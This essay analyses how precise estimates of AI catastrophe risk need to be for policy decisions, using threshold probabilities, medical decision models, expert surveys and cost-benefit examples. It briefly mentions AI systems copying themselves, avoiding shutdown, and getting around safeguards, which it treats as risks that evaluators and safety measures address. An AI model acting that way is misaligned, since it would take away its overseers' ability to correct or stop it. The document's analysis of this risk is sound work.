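# How precise an AI catastrophe estimate must be to settle a decision

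## When a risk estimate is precise enough to act on

A catastrophe estimate is a probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a specified catastrophe, such as human extinction, within a specified period. The worry behind such estimates is that developers may build systems more capable than people and then lose control of them. In conversation, people often use a looser version called P(doom), which is one person's probability that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, frequently with no date or definition of the event. Published estimates vary widely. Some people who have thought seriously about the question put the chance well below 1%, and others put it above 20%.

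Suppose a government is weighing a rule on AI development and consults two advisers. One puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, the other at 20%. These estimates differ by a factor of about 167, but the government may not need to find out who is right before it acts. For two options, there is often a probability of catastrophe at which they are equally good, called the threshold probability and written p*. If p* for the rule is 0.05%, both estimates are above it and both advisers should favour the rule. If p* is 1%, only the higher estimate is above it, so the choice depends on which adviser is right. The same reasoning applies to a funder choosing between grants or a laboratory deciding whether to release a model.

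Both advisers' figures are subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief, because there is no record of many civilisations building advanced AI from which to count how many survived. Someone who believes 20% should find the catastrophe about as surprising as drawing the only red ball from a bag of five, and someone who believes 0.12% should find it about as surprising as drawing the only red ball from a bag of more than 800.

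Degrees of belief affect a decision through the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If the catastrophe is extinction and we count only the 8.3 billion people now alive, the expected loss is about 1.7 billion lives at a probability of 20% and about 10 million at 0.12%. The expected loss is therefore very large even on the less worried adviser's estimate.

Some critics reject this kind of calculation. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the percentages the industry favours have no data behind them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, complains that nobody can prove or disprove such claims. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gave a partial answer in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger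 on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that people who make decisions about complex topics already rely on forecasts, mostly unspoken ones, and that writing the numbers down at least lets others see where they disagree.

### How far the estimates spread

Individual estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe range from almost 0 to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, lists the machine-learning pioneer Yann LeCun at under 0.01%, Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Insiders gave further estimates this autumn in a series of video interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press article on the interviews, reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares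 the chance of extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says it is at least 10% and calls that absurdly high. The organisation that filmed the interviews found its subjects through its own contacts and admits that they are not a representative sample.

A list like that is hard to use because the people on it are often answering different questions. Some estimate only the chance of extinction, while others also count futures in which people survive but are disempowered. The time period can also be misreported. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk quotes him correctly but a few lines later changes the decade to "by 2030".

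The best attempt to hold the question fixed came from the Forecasting Research Institute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with a small, selected group of 22 participants. The eleven who were skeptical of AI risk were nine superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and two domain experts. The eleven who were concerned were all domain experts, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community.

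Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" in which, for at least a million years starting before 2100, either world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. This definition is narrow enough to exclude a world in which AI systems hold all the power and a few billion people live on comfortably under them.

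The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would shift their views, most of them due to resolve by 2030. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median went from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not credit the other side's arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts instead cited the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

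Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI is coming, with medians of 90% (skeptics) and 88% (concerned) for AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They differed over what happens next and how fast. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The groups were close, at 40% (concerned) and 30% (skeptics), on the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. It still matters to anyone choosing a policy this decade, and waiting will not settle it soon. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the best shared crux, whether evaluators find AI with dangerous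 abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would close only about 5% of the gap when it resolves in 2030.

Those forecasts date from the spring of 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since. Newer panels give some indication of whether the range is out of date, though none was asked exactly the same question.

The largest survey, run by the research group AI Impacts since 2016, covers researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The group conducted the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the median answer had doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%. About 10% of the invited researchers responded, and probably few of them work at frontier companies. Some of the doubling may also reflect how coarse the answers are. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that its three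 wordings of the question already produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey wave that closed in June. Participants estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, and their answers depend on how fast AI advances up to 2030. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) gives a third set of figures, from users of the forecasting website Metaculus, as of March 2026.

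| Who estimated | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, 2023 (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI | By 2100 | 0.12% (median) |
| Concerned participants, 2023 (Rosenberg and colleagues) | The same | By 2100 | 20% (median) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment from AI | None given | 10% (median), 18.3% (mean) |
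| Metaculus users, March 2026 (*The Economics of p(doom)*) | Extinction or near-extinction, AI's share | By 2100 | About 3% (mean) |
| Experts, mid-2026, if AI progress is slow (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Experts, mid-2026, if AI progress is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | By 2100 | 10% (median) |

Changing the event in the question can move the estimate as much as changing the expert. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 2026 panel about an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert said 62%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which a separate panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within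 five years. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Figures like these are far above 0.12% mostly because the experts were asked about different events.

A median also doesn't show how much respondents disagree. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, so even the middle half of the answers span a factor of 25. Language models' answers vary far less than the researchers' do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models gave a median of 10% on the extinction-or-disempowerment question, with nine in ten answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from overlapping text, presumably including earlier surveys, so their agreement is a poor reason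 to think the uncertainty has shrunk.

From here on, the plausible range, meaning the span of estimates that informed people defend, runs from 0.12% to 20%. Both ends are estimates of the same event by the same date, and each is the median of a group whose members spent weeks discussing the question with their opponents. The later panel medians fall between them, but those panels estimated different events, which limits the comparison. Some estimates fall outside the range. LeCun's is lower and Irving's is higher, and in the AI Impacts survey, which asked about a broader event with no end date, 26% of the researchers gave 25% or more. A decision that is the same at 0.12% and at 20% may therefore still look wrong to someone who believes the risk is 50%.

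### Englander's procedure

Aryeh Englander worked out a way to use such a range during his doctoral research and as part of Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), a project to map the arguments about AI risk. He says most of it is ordinary probabilistic risk assessment. Unusually, he asks for the decision thresholds before the probability.

1. Find the probabilities at which decisions would change. People care about P(doom), he argues, because a higher figure makes them willing to accept larger sacrifices. At a very low probability they might refuse to restrict AI on this ground at all; at an extremely high one they might even start to consider bombing data centres. Somewhere between lie the cut-offs.
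2. Find the plausible range. A rough one will do at first. Englander prefers to combine expert judgements and quantitative models in a weighted average, and to record how likely each value of the probability is instead of settling on one number.
3. Compare the two. If no cut-off lies inside the range, stop. If one does, ask whether further analysis is worth its cost, which is a question about the value of information: the expected gain from learning something before choosing.
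4. If it is worth it, split the question into parts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did roughly this when he divided the risk into six sub-questions. Machine-learning researchers can then answer the machine-learning parts and economists the economic ones.
5. For each part, ask again whether a better answer could change the decision, and keep splitting until the effort no longer pays.

Englander's example has cut-offs at 10% and 90%. If every plausible estimate lies between them, the choice is the same and nobody needs a more precise figure, even if one person says 15% and another says 85%. The range from 0.12% to 20% is not precise enough, because it extends to both sides of the lower cut-off. If that cut-off were 25%, the whole range would fall below it and would be precise enough, even though the two advisers would still disagree as much as before.

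The size of a disagreement between estimates is a poor guide to whether it matters for a decision. If the decision changes at 10%, estimates of 0.12% and 9% lead to the same choice even though they differ 75-fold, while estimates of 9% and 11% lead to different choices.

The procedure has weaknesses. Englander himself says that deciding where the thresholds lie is much harder than stating that they exist, since it depends on how much risk people will tolerate as well as on facts about AI. Splitting the question also takes a lot of work. The first phase of MTAIR produced a 147-page report that mapped the arguments without putting numbers on them, and the team published it before the map was complete. Finally, the stopping rule depends on which range the analyst accepts. With a cut-off at 25%, an analyst who accepts 0.12% to 20% stops at the third step, while one who takes Irving's coin toss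 seriously has to continue.

### One bit, a factor of ten, or something finer

In *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, Mo Putera asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how precise these estimates need to be in practice. He started from forecasts of when artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches people across the board, will arrive. He had concluded that, for AI governance, it was enough to know whether this would happen before or after about 2030, which is a single bit of information. He asked whether it is likewise enough to know that P(doom) is above or below some level, or whether people need the right order of magnitude (0.1%, 1%, 10%, over 50%) or something else.

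Putera found few concrete answers. One writer he cites holds that the exact position between 1% and 99% hardly changes priorities, which reduces the estimate to a single bit of information. The researcher Carl Shulman disagrees but doesn't give the explicit cut-offs Putera wanted. As an illustration, Putera made up some cut-offs under which racing to build advanced AI would be acceptable with less concern about catastrophe below 2%, a last resort between 2% and 10%, and definitely ruled out above 10%. He was also unsure whether Carlsmith changed any recommendations after raising his estimate from about 5% to over 10%.

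Putera suspected that the easy answer was "it depends on who is deciding". That is right, but it also helps to look at the options and the thresholds between them. With two options and one threshold, an estimate only has to show which side of the threshold the risk is on, however large or small the numbers are. Putera's invented policy has three options and two thresholds, so the estimate has to place the risk in the correct band of three, and the middle band, from 2% to 10%, spans less than an order of magnitude. A regulator who can tighten a rule by degrees may face many thresholds close together. Even small revisions to the estimate can then matter, although choosing a neighbouring setting by mistake will usually do little harm.

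Some people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe think their estimates fall on the same side of the threshold for action. One skeptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should bring the same policy response, since both are far too high. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay said much the same of 2% and 17%. They may be right, but 0.12% is about an eighth of the lowest of those figures. Whether an estimate that low should bring the same response depends on the threshold for the particular measure, which depends on the measure's cost, the share of the risk it removes and the size of the loss.

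## The probability at which a decision changes

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient before they know whether the patient has the disease, and the treatment may harm someone who is healthy. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how to calculate the probability of disease above which treating is the better choice. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a commentary by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi from about 25 years later, lists the assumptions behind the calculation. The patient either has one particular illness or doesn't, and an effective treatment exists. A sick patient who goes untreated loses a finite benefit, and anyone who takes the treatment, sick or healthy, suffers a finite harm.

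Suppose that treating a sick patient brings a net benefit B and that treating a healthy one does a net harm H. If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. Treating and not treating are equally good when pB = (1 − p)H, and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = H / (H + B)

If the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, the doctor should treat once the disease is more than 10% likely. If the benefit and harm are equal, the disease has to be more likely than not. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* describes examples of a low and a high threshold. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when they think it improbable. But they want to be nearly certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before they give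 toxic chemotherapy.

Pauker and Kassirer later added the option of running a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

Doctors don't use the method much. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, say that it often produces thresholds far from the ones doctors follow, partly because people misapply it. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, blame the need to put a number on every harm and benefit in advance. They suggest starting from the probability p and asking whether B is more than (1 − p)/p times H, in which case treatment is the better choice. In one of their cases,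 a healthy 40-year-old woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and her chance of developing a symptomatic infection is about 6%. Treating her would be the better choice only if letting an infection develop were more than about 16 times as bad as treating her unnecessarily. Nixon and colleagues doubt that it is, and they advise waiting.

The same question applies to the government's two advisers. At 20%, acting is justified only if failing to act when a catastrophe is coming is at least 4 times as bad as acting when none is. At 0.12%, it must be about 832 times as bad. Someone who can't put a dollar value on human extinction may still be able to judge whether it is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary regulation. But the comparison should include only the part of the catastrophe that the regulation would have prevented, which may be small.

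### From treatments to protective measures

To allow for measures that only partly work, let C be the cost of a measure, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and r the relative risk reduction, meaning the fraction of the existing risk that the measure removes. Without the measure the expected loss is pL. With it, the risk falls to p(1 − r), so the total expected cost is C + p(1 − r)L. The measure is worth taking when the second figure is smaller, which happens when p × r × L is greater than C. The threshold is therefore:

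p* = C / (rL)

This is Pauker and Kassirer's formula in different notation. If no catastrophe was coming, the measure's only effect is its cost, so H = C. If one was coming, the measure prevents it with probability r but still has to be paid for, so B = rL − C. H + B is then rL, and H / (H + B) becomes C / (rL). An easy mistake is to use rL for B, forgetting that B is a net benefit. This gives C / (C + rL), which is almost right for a cheap measure but noticeably too low for an expensive one.

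Djulbegovic and colleagues derive the same formula in a medical context and apply it to rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. In a trial of patients who had already had one clot, 7.1% of those on a placebo had another within 6 to 12 months, against 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%. The drug also raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. For a patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold is 4.8% divided by 0.812, or 5.9%, so a patient with the average risk of 7.1% should take the drug. The threshold depends heavily on the patient's values, falling to 4.4% for someone who thinks a bleed is three-quarters as bad as a clot and to 0.3% for someone who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot.

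Djulbegovic and colleagues also show that counting the probability twice gives the wrong threshold. A doctor who enters the 7.1% in the formula as the size of the loss, and also asks how probable a clot is, gets a threshold of 83%, which no guideline recommends. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to cut the loss from extinction to a fifth of its size because extinction is only 20% likely, and then compare the resulting threshold, which would be five times too high, with 20%.

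Outside medicine, analysts often calculate the threshold because they don't trust the probability. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) considered three measures meant to prevent a repeat of the attacks of 11 September 2001. They calculated how likely an attack that would otherwise succeed must be for each measure to pay for itself, and left officials to judge whether the threat was that high. Extra barriers that protect the cockpit while its door is open cost $13.5 million a year and pay for themselves if the chance of such an attack is above 0.5% a year. Arming pilots pays for itself above 2% a year. The air marshal service costs $1.2 billion a year and would pay for itself only if there were more than two such attacks every year.

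Extinction can happen only once, so the equivalent of the air marshals' result is a threshold above 100%. This occurs whenever C is greater than rL, and no catastrophe estimate can then justify the measure.

Some critics think probabilistic methods suit terrorism badly because terrorists adapt to defences. Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists are less adaptive than people expect. Their reply may not apply to AI, because a highly capable system that tried to get around a safeguard might be good at it. The objection matters more for r than for p, because a safeguard that worked on weaker systems could remove a smaller share of the risk from stronger ones.

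### Three measures and two advisers

Suppose the government's advisers agree about everything except the probability. They put the loss from an existential catastrophe at 1,000 units, and they agree that each of three possible measures would remove a tenth of the risk. The measures cost 0.01, 1 and 30 units. Since rL is 100 units, the thresholds are 0.01%, 1% and 30%. (Only the ratio of cost to loss matters. If the loss is the 8.3 billion people now alive, a unit is 8.3 million lives and the cheap measure costs the equivalent of 83,000.)

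| Measure | Cost | p* | Net gain if the risk is 0.12% | Net gain if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.01 | 0.01% | +0.11 | +19.99 |
| Middle | 1 | 1% | −0.88 | +19 |
| Expensive | 30 | 30% | −29.88 | −10 |

The advisers can agree to take the cheap measure and reject the expensive one without settling their argument, because the cheap one is worth taking at every estimate in the plausible range and the expensive one isn't worth taking at any of them. They can't agree on the middle measure. If the 0.12% adviser is right, adopting it wastes 0.88 units, and if the 20% adviser is right, rejecting it gives up 19 units. The second mistake is much larger, but how much that should matter depends on how likely each adviser is to be right.

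Estimates outside the range change even the easy decisions. LeCun, who puts the probability under 0.01%, should reject the cheap measure, and Irving, who puts it at 50%, should pay for the expensive one and expect to gain 20 units.

The estimate and the threshold must also describe the same event. Experts gave a 62% probability to an event with as few as 50 deaths. That estimate does not justify adopting the expensive measure, even though it is well above the 30% threshold, because the threshold was calculated for a loss of 1,000 units and 50 lives are a tiny fraction of one unit.

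The estimate and the threshold must also cover the same period. The two advisers' estimates run to 2100. If the middle measure costs 1 unit once and protects people until then, its threshold is 1% over the whole period. If it costs 1 unit every year, and each payment protects people for that year only, the threshold is 1% a year. A 20% risk spread evenly over 75 years is only about 0.3% a year, so even the more worried adviser should reject the measure if it requires annual payments.

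### How wrong an estimate can be

The margin, p / p*, shows how far an estimate is from the threshold and which side it is on. A margin above 1 means the measure is worth taking, and a margin of 12 means it would still be worth taking if the true risk were a little over a twelfth of the estimate. If an estimate may be wrong by up to a factor of k in either direction, it settles the choice when p / k is above p* or when p × k is below it.

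The 0.12% adviser's estimate is 12 times the probability at which the cheap measure becomes worth taking, so it could be ten times too high without changing the choice. The 20% adviser's estimate is 2,000 times that probability. Both advisers reject the expensive measure, but the 0.12% adviser's estimate would have to be 250 times too low to change that choice, while the 20% adviser's would have to be only 1.5 times too low. The 20% adviser should therefore be much more open to reconsidering.

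The rule also applies to the whole plausible range, from 0.12% to 20%. The midpoint, measured in ratios, is about 1.55%, and each end is a factor of about 13 away from it, so the range is equivalent to an estimate of about 1.55% that could be off by a factor of 13. That estimate is 155 times the cheap measure's threshold and about a nineteenth of the expensive one's. Both thresholds are more than a factor of 13 away, so both choices are settled. The estimate is only 1.55 times the middle threshold, so it would have to be accurate to within a factor of 1.55 to settle that choice.

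Factors suit this purpose better than percentage points because the estimates vary so widely. An error of half a percentage point hardly matters for an estimate of 20%, but an estimate of 0.12% that is half a point too low is less than a fifth of the true value.

### Percentage points and shares of the risk

All of this assumes that a measure removes a fixed share of whatever risk exists. If a measure instead removes a fixed number of percentage points (its absolute risk reduction), the starting level of risk doesn't affect the decision. The measure is worth taking if the points removed, multiplied by L, exceed C. At a cost of 1 unit, it breaks even when it removes 0.1 points, whether the risk starts at 5% or 50%.

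In medicine, the final decision depends on the *absolute* reduction in risk. Doctors often express this as the number of patients they have to treat to prevent one bad event, which is 1 divided by the absolute reduction. *When should an effective treatment be used?* argues that doctors should treat when this number is below the level at which a treatment's risks equal its benefits. For the middle measure, that level is 1,000, meaning that it would have to be applied in 1,000 worlds like ours to prevent one catastrophe. The measure cuts the risk by a tenth. On the 20% estimate, that is 2 percentage points, so preventing one catastrophe takes 50 worlds and the measure is well worth taking. On the 0.12% estimate, it takes about 8,300 worlds and the measure is not worth taking.

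The fixed-points assumption has a limit, because a measure can't remove more risk than there is. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% can believe that a treaty removes 3 points of it, but for someone who thinks the risk is 0.12%, even a perfect treaty removes only 0.12 points and is not worth 3% of L. To accept the middle measure, which has to remove 0.1 points, the second person would have to think that it removes 83% of the risk.

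Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the measure. Djulbegovic and colleagues assume that most treatments cut risk by a roughly constant share across patients. There are no trials for AI, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) contains a model that falls somewhere between the two assumptions. It starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that the paper treats as the upper end of a range. It assumes that a 12-month pause in AI development would lower this to 40%. For other starting risks, it assumes that the pause removes the same share of the hazard, the danger that builds up over time. If the total hazard is h, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−h), and the pause removes about 63% of h.

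| Risk without the pause | Risk with it | Share of the risk removed | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 62% | 6.2 |
| 25% | 10.1% | 60% | 14.9 |
| 60% | 28.7% | 52% | 31.3 |
| 75% | 40% | 47% | 35 |
| 90% | 57.2% | 36% | 32.8 |

At low starting risks the pause removes a nearly constant share of the risk, and between 60% and 90% it removes a nearly constant number of percentage points. This is because when the hazard is very large, what remains after the pause is often enough to cause a catastrophe anyway. Under this rule the pause would remove about 63% of a 0.12% starting risk and about 60% of a 20% starting risk, so the formula with a constant r is a good approximation across the plausible range. The 40% is a judgement and nobody has measured it, but the pattern in the table would look similar with a different figure.

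The forum post *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that the level of risk hardly matters anywhere between 1% and 99%, the view Putera came across. In the discussion below the post, its author argues that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% would both make the expected value of the future ten times greater. This is wrong about the first cut, which raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, a 1.1-fold increase. The second raises it from 1% to 10%, a tenfold increase.

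The paper's conclusion that the starting point doesn't matter much is still right for this comparison. Both cuts raise the chance of survival by nine points, which is worth 90 units either way. When the sacrifice is a fixed amount, the decision depends on the difference in expected value, not the ratio. The ratio matters if the sacrifice is a share of the future's value, which only survivors give up. Cutting the risk from 99% to 90% would then be worth giving up as much as nine-tenths of that value, but cutting it from 10% to 1% would be worth giving up only about one-eleventh.

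Reductions of the same number of percentage points aren't necessarily equally difficult to achieve. Cutting a risk from 10% to 1% removes nine-tenths of it, while cutting it from 99% to 90% removes one-eleventh. A measure that removed nine-tenths of a 99% risk would lower it by about 89 percentage points.

A related argument is that the decision should depend on the chance that the actor averts the catastrophe, not on P(doom). It comes up in debates about whether working on AI safety is a "Pascal's mugging", in which someone makes a bad choice because it offers a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Defenders of the work sometimes answer that the chance of catastrophe isn't tiny, but a donor could believe that the risk is 50% and still have almost no chance of changing the outcome.

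This is correct, and the formula already includes it, because the chance of averting the catastrophe is p × r. Suppose a donation removes a billionth of the risk. If the risk is 20%, the donation has a 2 in 10 billion chance of averting the catastrophe, which, multiplied by 8.3 billion people, saves about 1.7 lives in expectation. If the risk is 0.12%, the chance is about 1 in a trillion, and the donation saves about a hundredth of a life. So p still matters unless the donor can estimate p × r directly, which seems hard to do without a view on p. Some safety work might also make a catastrophe more likely, for example by helping AI companies build powerful systems sooner. The chance of causing harm has to be subtracted from r, and if r is then negative, the work isn't worth doing at any value of p.

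The forum post seems to me only partly wrong about one kind of decision, choosing among AI safety projects.

 

The value of a project per unit of cost is p × r × L / C. All AI safety projects share the same p and L, so their ranking depends only on r / C. Two funders whose risk estimates differ by a factor of 167 can therefore agree on which project to fund first, but they will disagree about where to stop. In the running example, both would start with the cheap measure, but the funder who believes the risk is 0.12% should stop there, while the one who believes it is 20% should go on to fund the middle measure. For this reason, one respondent to the post, who works on setting priorities, objected that credible estimates are critical for deciding budgets and would be worth more than billions of dollars spent on reducing the risk.

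## Decisions that a rough estimate can settle

The 2022 forum post *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that a rough estimate is enough for most purposes. It argues that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century is plausibly above 1%, while nuclear war, pandemics and other threats each seem less than 1% likely to cause one. On this argument, AI is the most important existential risk whether its true probability is 1% or 99%. The post adds that people should fund much the same projects at either figure, because they need to try as many things as possible, and quickly.

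Some people reject the 1% starting point, including the skeptics, whose estimate is 0.12%. One commenter on the post observed that people disagree even about the order of magnitude, and about whether they mean 1% over the next ten years or the next eighty. The post's author conceded that "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" better described what doesn't matter. This is a much weaker claim, because plausible estimates span more than two orders of magnitude.

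The claim that no other risk reaches 1% depends on whose figures one uses. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Shulman and Thornley cite in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 0.1% from nuclear war, 3% from engineered pandemics and 10% from AI. Given his figures for the other risks, AI ranks first only if its probability is above about 3%, a cut-off inside the plausible range. The claim also depends on which events count. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%, and Shulman and Thornley think such a war could kill billions of people, but most of that 5% doesn't count as existential risk because humanity might still recover.

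The commenter also pointed out that the largest risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on, because that depends on how much a donor can reduce it. The size of the AI risk matters when a funder compares AI with pandemics, but not when the funder ranks AI safety projects against each other. If a dollar removes twice as large a share of the pandemic risk as of the AI risk, an AI catastrophe has to be twice as likely as a pandemic for AI to be an equally good use of the dollar, so the cut-off rises from 3% to 6%. The author agreed with the objection and knew of no work that estimated how much different projects reduce the risk.

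One question in the post is whether there is any project that people should exclude if the risk is 1 to 10% but include if it is 90 to 99%. The expensive measure in the running example is such a project. It costs 30 units, so it loses at least 20 units at any risk up to 10% and gains at least 60 at any risk of 90% or more. Another commenter compared humanity to someone in a car whose brakes have failed on a steep road above a cliff, who needs to know only that the danger is large enough to worry about. That is true of the person in the car, who has no better use for the time left. A government has other uses for its money, so it also needs to know whether the danger is large enough to justify the spending.

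The post's conclusion holds for cheap projects, although Shulman argued in his reply that the estimate can decide which direction a policy should take. Both advisers would adopt the cheap measure, and neither has to rank AI against pandemics first.

### A package of measures for governments

Shulman and Thornley apply the test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution rules. The agencies start from the value of a statistical life, the amount a large group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. Economists estimate it from what people spend on products such as smoke alarms and from the extra pay for dangerous work. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's main figure was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

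A catastrophe here means any event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war gives a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade if the risk is constant. The average American's chance of dying in such an event in the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley list measures that the US government could fund for a decade, such as vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control work and research on AI safety. They put the cost at under $400 billion and assume that the whole package lowers the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation is arithmetic:

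1. At least 5 in 9 people would die in the catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit may come only at the end of the decade. Discounting it at 7% a year, the highest rate that US regulators use, leaves $646 billion.

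The package passes even with deliberately pessimistic inputs, with benefits about 1.6 times its cost. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction, which raises the ratio above 5. If they also use the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, the ratio is above 20. If the package removes a fixed share of whatever risk exists, then at a ratio of 20 the risk estimate could be twenty times too high and the government should still pay.

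The weak point is the estimate of how much the package would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. That would remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk. They call this a low bar but don't defend it in detail, and they admit that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do.

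Some of the pandemic measures can be justified without the catastrophe estimate. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. Any reduction in the risk of a pandemic that kills billions would be an additional benefit.

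AI research has no such track record, but it is a small part of the package, at no more than $10 billion. On the pessimistic inputs, its benefits would cover that cost if it removed about 0.0015 percentage points of risk over the decade. For the adviser who puts the risk at 20% by 2100, spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.06% of the decade's risk. For the adviser who puts it at 0.12%, it is about a tenth, or about 4% with the $11.8 million figure and 3% discounting. Both advisers can therefore support the research if they think it would remove a tenth of the risk, as the measures in the running example do.

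The threshold also depends on who pays. On the pessimistic inputs, a measure that cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone. It would be worth funding for a group of countries that shared the cost, because the benefit would then include the losses prevented among all their citizens.

### Jones's spending model

Shulman and Thornley ask whether to buy one package, while Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large the budget should be. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes AI development as given, though he has separately modelled how much risk is worth accepting for faster growth.

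He starts from a value of $10 million per life, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). The sum can exceed a year's GDP because the $10 million covers perhaps forty remaining years of life. Spread over two decades, $100,000 is roughly 5% of GDP a year. Spending that much makes sense only if it removes the whole risk, so the calculation must also include how effective the spending is.

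Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison and says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* adds that Covid's deaths and costs were obvious, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what spending would achieve.

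In the model, a typical person gives up part of their income every year until a fixed date, when extinction either happens or doesn't. Spending more lowers the risk, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending can ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
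| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

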